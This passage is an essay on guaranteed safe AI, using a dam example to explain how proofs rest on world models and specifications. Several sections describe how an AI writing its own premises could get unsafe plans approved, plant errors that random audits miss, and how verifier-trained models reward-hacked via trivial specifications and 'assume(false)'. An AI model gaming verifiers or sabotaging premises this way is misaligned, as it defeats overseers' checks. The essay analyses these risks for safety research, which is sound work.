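# Trusting World Models and Safety Specifications Written by AI

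## What a proof about an AI system certifies

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects. David Dalrymple and co-authors named the family in 2024. They were mainly concerned with AI systems that have a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence, and with those used where a mistake can kill people.

Every approach in the family combines three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It produces a certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that a small checker can confirm without relying on its source.

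Many AI researchers use "world model" to mean the internal representation with which a robot or a self-driving car predicts what will happen next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that these learned models predict well but usually leave out what a safety argument needs, such as operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and limits on acceptable behaviour. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are associated with poor visibility, but an engineer who has to vouch for the car wants to know how worsening visibility affects safety, which is a causal question. In guaranteed safe AI, by contrast, the world model is a premise of a proof, so it has to include the assumptions.

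### A dam with a proof

Suppose an AI operates a dam. The water level is 80 today and must stay below 100. Adding or releasing one unit of water changes the level by one. The AI proposes to release 4 units a day for the next 10 days.

In the world model, tomorrow's level equals today's level plus today's inflow minus today's release, and the inflow is at most 5 units on any day. The safety specification is that the level stays below 100 on every day from day 0 to day 10. The remaining step is to prove that the plan meets the specification if the model is correct.

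We can prove by induction that the level on day t is at most 80 + t. This holds on day 0, when the level is 80. If it holds on one day, it also holds on the next, because at most 5 units come in and 4 go out, so the level rises by at most 1. The level is therefore at most 90 through day 10, which is below 100.

Now let it rain harder than the model allows, so that the true inflow is 7 a day. The level rises by 3 a day, passes the limit on day 7, when it stands at 101, and reaches 110 on day 10. The dam has failed its specification and the proof is still valid. Its theorem has the form "if the inflow is never more than 5 a day, and the rule holds, then the level stays below 100 for ten days", and a wet week does nothing to make that false. It only takes away the reason anyone had for caring about it. (The plan would in fact have survived any steady inflow under 6 a day. The whole margin of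 safety in the example lies between 5 and 6, and no step of the proof bears on whether 5 was the right number.)

Real specifications are often less strict than this one. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme she directs at ARIA, a British research funding agency, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. For the dam, that might be a proof that the plan adds less than one in a million to the probability of reaching 100. That bound is still computed inside a model, and somebody has to have put the chances of heavy rain into it.

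### Why the checker need not trust the author

Even if the AI running the dam also wrote the proof and nobody trusts the AI, a checker can accept the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The only inventive step in the dam proof was thinking of the line 80 + t. A little arithmetic then shows whether the line holds at the start, continues to hold from each day to the next, and stays under 100 until day 10. A bad line would fail one of these checks, whether the AI found it by skill or after ten thousand wrong guesses, and whatever the AI intended.

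*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) compares this asymmetry to the complexity class NP. For problems in NP, the work of checking a solution grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, even where the work of finding one grows exponentially. Computer scientists turned the asymmetry into a working technique called proof-carrying code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes a certifying compiler, which either fails or returns both the compiled program and a proof that the program meets a stated specification. The user checks the proof on his own machine, so he doesn't have to trust the supplier of the program or the compiler. The supplier can leave out most of the proof if he sends enough hints for a specialised checker to rebuild it with little computation.

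Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a machine can check), works the same way. One small program, the kernel, checks every finished proof, so the human or AI that wrote the proof does not have to be trusted. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, gives this design as the reason Lean suits mathematics done with AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is also much harder for an AI to "reward hack", that is, to satisfy without doing the task, because the AI has to prove its program correct in all cases, not just the few that a tester thought of. That seems right when someone else has fixed the statement to be proved, but an AI that also chooses the statement can choose one that is easy to prove.

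### What stays on trust

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a certificate to mean what it is supposed to mean, but that the certificate does not check. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's work on computer security in 1981. For the dam, the trusted base includes the bound of 5, the bookkeeping rule, the gauge that read 80, the gate that is supposed to let out exactly 4 units, the choice of 100 as the limit and 10 days as the period, and the checker and its logic.

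Engineers have become good at reducing how much of the proof-checking process must be trusted. *QED at Large* recounts that Appel and colleagues set out in 2003 to find how small a practical checker for proof-carrying code could be, and got it under 2,700 lines. Early proof-carrying code required trust in both the checker and the rules of its safety logic. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for small programs that users load into the core of an operating system. Its design proves both the checker and the rules correct, so neither has to be taken on trust.

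*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) introduces CertiBlock, a tool that rewrites programs made of visual blocks, like those of the teaching language Scratch. A bug in its optimizer or test harness, which total 5,352 lines, cannot make it accept a bad rewrite, because a trusted checker recomputes every fact it relies on and rejects any rewrite it cannot verify. But most of the checker consists of conditions, one set for each class of edit, that encode what its designers know about how such programs behave on screen. An audit found cases where the checker accepted bad rewrites, two of them caused by the rules for deleting dead code. These mistakes were in the domain knowledge, so a logician would have had no special advantage in finding them.

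Even a carefully maintained kernel can have bugs. Patrick Hulin, with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's kernel that let a malicious program running in the same process trick it into accepting a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers fixed it in a Lean (2026) release on 22 July. The practical damage looks small, because such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect the procedure the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

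The premises are a bigger worry, and the best evidence for this comes from the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code and, for some processors, to the binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a proper state, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can travel, which the developers know is false because the model leaves out timing. The theorem therefore holds only for the channels in the model, as in the example of the dam with its inflow of 5. The developers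 advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems". This is a judgment and not a count of failures, but few groups are better placed to make it.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification relative to the model. Validation is checking that the model and the specification are the right ones. For the dam, verification checks whether releasing 4 a day keeps the water under 100 if no more than 5 a day comes in. Validation checks whether 5 is a fair bound for this river in this season, and whether the structure is safe up to 100. Rain gauges, old flood records and a hydrologist can help with validation, but a better theorem prover can't. The seL4 developers hold that a proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to validate by other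 means.

Logicians draw the same distinction. *QED at Large* describes how Pollack separated the formal question of whether a proof is derivable in a given system from the informal question of whether it has the meaning people attach to it. A computer can reduce the formal question to whether we trust a small, readable checker, but it can't do the same for the informal one.

In their advice on proof checking, Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. For the riskiest cases, including unaligned AI, they recommend a tool called comparator. The user first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both, and confirms that it proves the user's statement. The developers note that users must still trust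 several things, including the soundness of the logic and the security of the sandbox. Users must also trust that their own statement contains no human error or misleading presentation.

The strictest available procedure starts from a statement that a person wrote and understands. If the AI writes the statement too, comparator only matches one piece of the AI's text against another, and every check will pass.

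### Two ladders

Dalrymple and co-authors rank the options for a world model from Level 0 to Level 5. A higher level would give more safety if people could reach it. The table applies this scale to the dam.

| Level | World model | For the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on past seasons, with no figure for inflow anywhere |
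| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models from human scientists | A network that proposes models of the river, tested against the hydrologists' published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly made with machine help, that human experts audit in full | A model running from rain to run-off to water level, in which hydrologists have read every line |
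| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of basic physical laws | A model of the river with a proof that ties it to the physics of water |
| 5 | None; the guarantee covers all possible worlds | Out of reach, since no gate is large enough for an unlimited inflow |

A probabilistic causal model specifies which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. Such models first appear at Level 2, where a machine writes them and people check only a sample of its work. At Level 3, AI may write the models and people audit everything. This is a lot of work for the auditors, but they can read a causal model, unlike a black-box simulator.

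The scale for safety specifications has eight levels, from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification at all. Level 7 encodes everything that people might want in every context, and nobody claims to know how to write that. The levels between run roughly from judgments that a model has learned from people to explicit formal statements. Here too, a machine can draft while people audit. "Below 100 for ten days" is explicit and easy to audit, but it is narrow, because it would allow the AI to empty the reservoir onto the town downstream.

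People can write a model with a single number for inflow without AI. But a real river basin has snow, soil, other dams upstream and farmers who draw water when they choose, and specialists could take years to model all of that. This is why Dalrymple and co-authors expect AI to do much of the writing for systems too complex for people to model by hand, which are also the systems where a guarantee would be most valuable. Ammann, one of the co-authors, lists water and wastewater operations, power grids, epidemics and clinical trials among the possible applications of her programme. She wants teams of people and AI systems to write the world models and specifications together, using tools built for formal documents and proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

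In late 2025 ARIA stopped funding specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive soon in general-purpose models anyway. Ammann argues that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so human auditors have to understand both. Critics object that this only moves trust from the AI's answers to the documents its proofs rely on. Dalrymple and co-authors reply with an analogy to chess, where a person can check the rules without being able to judge a champion program's moves.

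## How trust moves from the AI's answer to the model behind the proof

The chess analogy works because chess has no rules beyond the written ones. A river's behavior isn't determined by the rules we write down, so a model of it can be short and clear and still be wrong about the water.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this point, though he likes formal verification. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs, and in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he agrees that proofs belong in a portfolio of safety methods. But he thinks their advocates claim too much. Someone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough, so he thinks they have moved the problem without solving it. He would rather advocates spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could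 go wrong and why anyone expects that it will or won't.

The world model matters so much because nobody can prove much about the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small AI model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Nora Ammann largely agrees with him on this in her reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment there, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper that named the family, describes the alternative, a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI can run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand the AI, but a lot then depends on what the gatekeeper requires it to prove.

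Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed proofs of safety for machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board, say, would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This theorem contains almost no biology, because the board's list supplies it. If the board lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. Trust has moved here too, from the machine's operator to a committee of specialists, which seems an improvement. The objection matters most when we have to trust the AI again.

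### Missing rules and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives reasons to expect that the model will be wrong. A proof needs rules to reason from, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. Even with the rules, a prover would need to know the system's starting state in enough detail to apply them, and collecting those data can be the most difficult and expensive part of building a model. To show how far current simulations fall short, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. He thinks that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, would require simulating the whole body over several years. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) concede part of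 this argument in a footnote, where they note that the laws of physics do not by themselves supply the initial conditions.

Ammann thinks Dickson asks for the wrong kind of knowledge. Predicting exactly how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of data. But to guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, she argues, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which only requires modeling tiny patches of cell membrane. This test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, since over-approximations usually exclude some safe cases. The dam proof supports her on initial conditions, since it needs one gauge reading and a ceiling on inflow but no data about clouds.

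But Ammann's argument assumes that the danger comes from a virus using its proteins to enter cells. Dickson's essay mentions another route, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. This doesn't refute Ammann, who was talking about viruses. It does mean that proving something cannot infect cells doesn't prove it is harmless, and only someone who knows some biology would notice the difference.

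### When the untrusted party writes the premises

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson argue mostly that the modelling is too difficult, even for an honest author. The objection is stronger if the model's author is the AI that the proof is supposed to constrain. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the supplier writes the proof but does not choose what it must prove.

Suppose the AI that runs the dam is rewarded for generating electricity, and a fuller reservoir generates more, so it plans to release only 4 units a day. The proof fails with an inflow bound of 7 but succeeds with a bound of 5. Both bounds look reasonable, and an AI that writes down 5 gets its plan approved with a proof in which every step is valid. A hydrologist could write down 5 by mistake, but she wouldn't know which plan would depend on it, so her mistakes would sometimes block a good plan and sometimes pass a bad one. The AI's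 wrong bounds would tend to be ones that let its plan through. This could happen without malice if the AI had learned only that some premises get plans approved.

A clever AI could also hide dangerous content in the details of a solution that passes every check. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which would convey at most one bit of information. This severely restricts the AI, but only if someone else posed the problem. An AI that writes the world model decides which quantities to include and what range to allow for each, and no theorem can establish that a model of a river, for example, is the only correct one.

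Ammann accepts the main point about authorship. She doesn't want to automate world modelling fully, because that would expose people to the AI's errors and possibly its scheming. But her approach uses AI to help write models too big for people to write alone, so it relies most on human auditors when they have the most to read.

### How doubt about the model limits the guarantee

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let b be the probability of harm that the proof allows, and let d be the probability that the model is wrong on a point that matters to the proof. Harm can happen while the model is right, with probability at most b, or while it is wrong, with probability at most d. Therefore

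total risk ≤ d + b.

If the proof bounds the risk at one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the total risk is at most 0.010000001, or about 1%. A stronger theorem with a bound of one in a trillion would lower that total by less than a billionth, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it.

Dickson has a real case that looks much like this. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and it ensured that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. It did not cover the rest of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that puts software at roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would bring the failure rate down from about 50% to about 40%. (They pool missions from different eras, so they are no forecast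 for the next one.)

The sum d + b is an upper limit on the risk, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If the inflow turns out to be 5.5 a day, the dam's premise is false, but the water still only reaches 95. If h is the chance of harm when the model is wrong, the model contributes d × h to the risk. With honest errors h might be 10%, so a 1% doubt about the model would add 0.1%. An AI that plants an error will choose one that serves its goal, and if that goal is harmful, h is close to 1. The estimate of d also becomes less reliable, because people would probably base a figure like 1% on their experience with models whose authors were not trying to deceive them.

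*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does a similar calculation in another footnote, for plans that take many steps. If the model has a chance e of being wrong at each step, the chance of no error is 1 − e for one step and (1 − e)^n for n steps. Even if the proof is perfect, the guarantee can't be stronger than this probability.

| Steps | Guarantee if e = 0.001 | Guarantee if e = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
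| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

If a model errs once in a thousand steps, its guarantee is good over ten steps but falls below 50% over 1,000. A dam with one decision a day reaches 1,000 steps in less than three years. A controller that adjusts the gate every minute reaches them in under 17 hours, although its error e per step should be much smaller.

The formula requires e to be an upper limit on the chance of error at every step, whatever has happened so far and whatever the AI does next. An average isn't enough. Suppose a model is accurate in 999 situations out of 1,000 and badly wrong in the other. Its average error is 0.001, but an AI that has a reason to seek out that one situation can reach it on the first step, for which the formula gives 0.999. An AI that wrote the model could know which situation that is. Estimating e from past records doesn't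 solve this, because the estimate holds only for conditions like the recorded ones, and a capable AI may create new ones. The formula can also overstate the risk. If the model is either right throughout or wrong from the start, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.001, then 1,000 steps are no riskier than ten.

One way to keep n small, which Ammann quotes from the paper, is to deploy the AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. She also describes a design in which a simple backup controller stands by, and the verifier only has to confirm that the advanced controller will not, in the next step or two, take the system to a point from which the backup could not recover it. This makes the proofs much easier to find. But verifying again against the same model does not test the model itself. Ten periods of 100 days are still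 1,000 days that depend on the same inflow bound, so somebody has to use the breaks to check that bound against the river.

### Rules that engineers already trust

Omohundro replies to Dickson that the rules already exist. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models on top of them. The world's 5 million bridges fail so rarely that a collapse makes the news, he argues, because engineers have precise rules for building them and know where those rules apply. He says an AI that designs a bridge could attach a proof that the design follows the rules, and then nobody would have to trust the AI. He gives Hatfield-Dodds a similar answer in his comment under Ammann's reply, using the design rules of semiconductor makers as the example.

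One reader objected that the laws of physics do not supply a usable model. Engineers make different approximations for each application, rely on measurements, and overbuild to allow for whatever their models leave out. This is right about physics but does little to weaken the bridge example, because good design rules already require a safety margin. The example works because people wrote those rules without the AI and then tested them on a great many bridges. Like the biosafety board's list, the rules come from a source that deserves more trust than the AI. Omohundro's answer does not help with a system that has no such body of experience behind it, where the AI would have to write the rules itself.

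Another reader gave an example from software, where proofs ought to be easiest. A program could send ordinary requests to other people's database servers, and some sequence of those requests could trigger a bug that nobody has found. To prove the program harmless, you would need a model of every server it might reach, including the bugs. Omohundro's strategy is to design new systems that people can verify, which doesn't cover a server somebody else set up years ago. He acknowledges that older systems would stay vulnerable during the changeover, which he expects to be very hard.

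### Assumptions on paper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* first defends its approach by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that its own strategy writes them down. This is true, and writing the beliefs down is a real advantage. Developers who test an AI on thousands of cases before releasing it assume that the real cases will resemble the tests, but they may never have spelled out in what respects. If the dam's operators doubt the bound of 5, they can point to it and ask where it came from.

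But threat modelling also puts assumptions on paper, and it doesn't need a proof. A proof also shows that the listed assumptions are enough. For the dam, anyone can see that without a proof, but in a system with hundreds of interacting parts, people overlook combinations that a proof would catch. Which method deserves the effort depends on where the mistakes are likely to be. In an operating-system kernel, the combinations are a large part of the difficulty, so a proof is very useful. With a virus or a flood, the assumptions are the difficult part, so Hatfield-Dodds's advice looks better.

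Omohundro makes the stronger claim that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability in it. If he is right, proofs are necessary, but they may not be sufficient, because an AI that can find every hole in software will also look for holes in a proof's premises.

### Putting the doubt into the proof

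People can also build room for error into the model, which Ammann calls over-approximation. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is vague, but it can be correct, and a proof may need nothing more. The dam's operators could raise the inflow bound from 5 to 7. The plan to release 4 a day would then fail, but a release of 6 a day would pass by the same argument as before. The dam would release 20 more units of water over the ten days. With a bound of 20, even a release of 17 a day would not be enough, and the reservoir's gates might not be big enough to release that much.

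Hatfield-Dodds thinks sound models will usually be too loose to be useful, and in a comment under Ammann's reply he calls the opposite claim "risible". Ammann's best counterexample is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The contact between the rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to simulate, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody had certified how far off the approximation could be. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, which few people dispute, but not that anyone can bound the model's error.

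She does limit her claim to areas where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and she excludes chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because, he says, advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He asked for a demonstration project, which seems the right test, and arguments about what is possible in principle can't replace it.

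A proof can also account for doubt by using several models and giving each a probability. Suppose the hydrologists think it 90% likely that the inflow stays at or below 5, 9% likely that it peaks between 5 and 7, and 1% likely that it goes higher. Releasing 6 a day is safe in the first two cases, so the risk is at most 1%. This is better than a proof that ignores the second case, but the last 1% covers everything the models leave out, and further proof can't reduce it. Somebody also has to supply the three percentages. If the AI does, it decides how much its own model should be doubted, and it could understate the risk by writing 0.001% instead of 1%.

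A runtime monitor helps more with the remainder. It compares measurements with the model's predictions while the system runs, and if they disagree it hands control to a more cautious policy. With a true inflow of 7, the water stands at 83 after one day, above the model's maximum of 81, which leaves the operators about six days to open the gates before it reaches the limit. In the arithmetic above, a monitor lowers h, the chance that a wrong model leads to harm. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if you believed you had a guarantee. That is unfair to Ammann, who says the guarantees are about a model, though the word "guaranteed" can suggest otherwise. The dam is an easy case because water rises slowly and a gauge can measure it. A monitor helps much less if the damage happens in one step, or if the model leaves out the quantity that goes wrong.

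### Whether a dangerous AI shows that good models exist

The boldest defence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans in the real world, it would have to predict the world accurately, so accurate world models must be possible.

This argument works against the claim that the world is too messy to model. It works less well against Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson, who doubt that people will have such a model in a form they can check. The AI's predictions may come from a neural network that nobody can read. Also, an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose a part of the world where it predicts well, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan that the gatekeeper might let through. Even an unreliable AI can be dangerous if it gets to try often enough.

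In the comments under the announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, readers argued over how good the world model would have to be. A sceptic doubted that people could build a readable model as smart as the AI, even with vast amounts of AI labour. If the AI writes code, for example, a model that can't tell safe code from code that exploits an undiscovered flaw would have to block all of it, and telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. A defender of the paper replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the outputs the AI might produce. The defender said that proving a bridge will survive an earthquake of a certain size doesn't require modelling the climate, and that proving an AI will never copy itself to another computer requires very little modelling at all. The sceptic was not persuaded, because almost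 anything in the world can affect those variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

The defender and the sceptic seem to be right about different specifications. The defender's examples are narrow, and he granted that for some complex safety properties the model would probably have to be very smart. The sceptic granted that conventional tools already check some narrow properties, and asked what a world model would add. They could not agree on whether there are valuable tasks in between, too complicated for existing tools but possible to model without matching the AI's intelligence. As an example, the defender suggested proving whether a chemical is safe to swallow, using a detailed model of the human body, but nobody has that model yet.

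If such a model has to come from an AI because the AI is more capable, that capability is also a reason for caution. An AI that predicts the world better than its overseers do can also see better than they can where the model it wrote for them is wrong.

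## How a valid proof can rest on a wrong model or specification

The documents behind a proof can fail in ways other than a wrong inflow bound. A specification can be too weak, or the assumptions can contradict each other. The world model can leave something out, get a rule wrong, or treat a safe state and an unsafe one as the same. In all of these cases the verifier still accepts the proof. The best evidence of such failures comes from software, because programmers can run a program and see whether it does what they wanted.

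### Weak specifications

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and points out that the specification never required the output to contain the same items as the input. The specification is not faithful, because its meaning does not match the requirement behind it.

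Expert readers can miss a gap like this. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It was written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against conditions written alongside it. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but the empty list meets this specification too, because nothing requires the result to include every shared element.

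A specification can also be weak because it assumes too much about the input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training AI models to write verified programs, gives the example of an added condition that the input list is empty. A sorting program can then do nothing and still meet the specification.

Similarly, suppose the dam's specification required the water level to be below 100 on day 10, when it should have required this every day up to day 10. A plan that let the water reach 105 on day 6 and then opened the gates wide would pass.

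### Contradictory assumptions

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one line of the dam's world model limits the inflow to at most 5 a day, and another, copied from a flood study, puts it at 6 or more. These lines contradict each other, so one can prove from them that the level stays below 100 whatever the AI releases, and also that it stays below zero. A valid proof of a statement that is true for a trivial reason, such as this one, is called vacuous.

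Lahiri reports that automated checks on a set of specifications found two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors that human reviewers had missed. Programmers can also introduce a contradiction deliberately. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts the line "assume(false)", which programmers use while debugging a proof. Any program with that line in the right place will pass verification.

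Contradictory assumptions are easier to find than weak specifications, because finding them does not require knowing what the author wanted. One example that satisfies all the assumptions proves that they are consistent. For the dam, ten days with an inflow of 5 and a release of 4 would be enough. But the example has to cover the conditions that matter. If two assumptions conflict only when it rains hard, a dry week satisfies both, and the proof's conclusions about storms are still vacuous.

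### Errors in the world model

A successful proof is no evidence that the parts of a model it doesn't use are correct, and those parts may be missing a variable or a condition. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI write formal descriptions of a banking service that transfers money between accounts. The AI's version never required an account to belong to the user named as its owner, so it allowed transfers out of other people's accounts. Farchi noticed this on review and restored the condition. His main theorem, that transfers never change the total amount of money, was valid both before and after the correction because the total doesn't depend on who owns the accounts.

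The dam's model has the same weakness. Its only state is the water level behind the dam, so it leaves out the river below. Nobody can write a specification against side effects such as the AI's releases flooding the town downstream until somebody adds the river to the model.

A model may also have the wrong rule for how one state leads to the next. In the dam's model, water leaves on the day the AI orders its release. If the gates actually take three days to open, the level will reach 95 on day 3 and 100 on day 8, even though the inflow bound of 5 was right. Such a mistake can be very small. Amster and colleagues show a specification for a program that is meant to remove the first element of a list. Because one index is wrong, a program that meets the specification removes the last element instead.

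Finally, a model may merge states that ought to be separate. All models merge some states, because no model can track every detail. Suppose the dam's model records the level only as low (under 50), normal (50 to 104) or dangerous (105 and up). Levels 99 and 101 are then the same state, so a proof that the level never becomes dangerous still allows the water to stand at 101, which is unsafe. The modeller can fix this by counting a merged state as unsafe if any real state inside it is unsafe, which makes the model an over-approximation. Here that rule would forbid every plan, because the reservoir starts at 80, in the "normal" band, so the modeller would also need a boundary at 100.

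Merging water levels into bands can hide movement as well as danger. Suppose the bands are ten units wide and the water is at 82, rising by 1 a day. On most days the water stays in the same band, and a modeller might write a rule that it always does. A plan could then be proved safe for a hundred days, although the water would reach 100 on day 18. A sound model must let the water move up a band on any day. But with bands this wide, the model would let the water go from the 80s to the 100s in two days, and the proof would fail for some safe plans.

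### Mistakes, rewards and sabotage

If a document gives an inflow bound of 5 when the correct bound is 7, the error may come from a mistake, from training that rewarded passing, or from sabotage. The document looks the same in each case, so people choosing a check should consider what the author had to gain.

Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, so ordinary methods work well against them. A second reader will catch some, tests and measurements will catch others, and checking a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many remain. Some mistakes come from an ambiguous request. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each element or dropping every element that occurs more than once. Even a careful author can't settle this alone because, as Lahiri notes, only the user can say whether a specification is right.

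When a model is trained with rewards, its mistakes cluster where they raise its score. In the thesis, a 7-billion-parameter AI model was trained to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications. A program earned 1 point if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it altered the specification. The average score on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to a best of 0.581. In one of the five problems whose outputs the thesis examined, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. The model had not written or altered this specification, but it had learned which answers the verifier would accept.

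To fix this, the thesis used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each task for how well its specification matched the request, how much the specification gave away and how hard the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run, the score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Weak specifications probably accounted for part of the earlier gains, but the new run also used harder tasks and a different output format, so the size of that part is unclear.

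The problem gets worse if the AI also writes the specification. The AlphaVerus system (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, December 2024) translates verified programs and their specifications from Dafny to Verus, and uses its successes as examples for the next round. A filter removes bad translations. It bans commands such as "assume (false)", has a model compare each translation with the original, and has another model try to meet the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program passes, the filter discards the translation.

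The system then ran on 100 programs without the filter. It produced one program containing "assume (false)", which became an example, and soon the system was using that line in every program. When this was blocked, it found other tricks, including trivial specifications. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system copies bad translations that pass but not good ones that fail.

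Later work has moved such checks into training. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications and rewards it for ones that reject wrong outputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead freezes the specification so the model cannot change it, and lets an audit of the submitted program overrule the verifier. It does this because a verified program otherwise "certifies whatever the model chose to state". Freezing the specification seems more robust, as long as someone trustworthy wrote it. As the thesis found, a frozen specification can still be weak, so people also need to read a sample of what passed.

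Random sampling can catch honest mistakes but easily misses sabotage. Suppose honest mistakes have spoiled 50 of a model's 1,000 lines. An auditor who reads 50 lines at random will find at least one bad line more than nine times in ten. If an AI has planted a single bad line, the same auditor will find it only one time in twenty. A capable AI would also know which lines the auditor usually reads. The remaining defences are to read everything the proof depends on, or to have someone else write those parts. The verifier does not check whether a specification matches the requirement. Amster and colleagues used 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, and the verifier accepted the program in every case, as the makers of the test set had intended.

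### Why approved plans are worse than average

Reward pressure and sabotage both involve an author with an interest in the result. But even a model written in good faith becomes less reliable when an AI uses it to choose plans, because a plan is more likely to pass if the model's errors favour it.

Suppose the AI wants to release only 4 units a day for ten days at some time of the year. The model gives an inflow bound for each of the year's 36 ten-day periods. Inflow can actually reach 7 units a day in every period, so the plan is never safe. The model has the correct bound for 34 periods but gives 5 for the other two, because their records came from dry years. An auditor who tested the model on random periods would find it right 94% of the time, with an average error of 0.11 units a day. But the plan passes only in the two periods where the model is wrong, so every plan that gets approved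 is unsafe. The AI can find those periods without knowing where the errors are, by trying each period until the proof goes through.

This example is extreme because no period is really safe. If 18 of the 36 periods had a true maximum of 5 and the model had those right, the plan would pass in 20 periods and be unsafe in two of them. Then 10% of the approved plans would be unsafe, although the model would be wrong for only 6% of periods. The risk also depends on which approved plan the AI prefers. The two unsafe periods are the wettest of the 20, so they fill the reservoir fastest and generate the most electricity. An AI that has learned from experience to maximise electricity would tend to pick one of those two, and the risk of an unsafe plan would be close to 100%.

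Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the model wrongly passes a bad plan with probability p, and its errors on different plans are independent, then the chance that at least one of n bad plans passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

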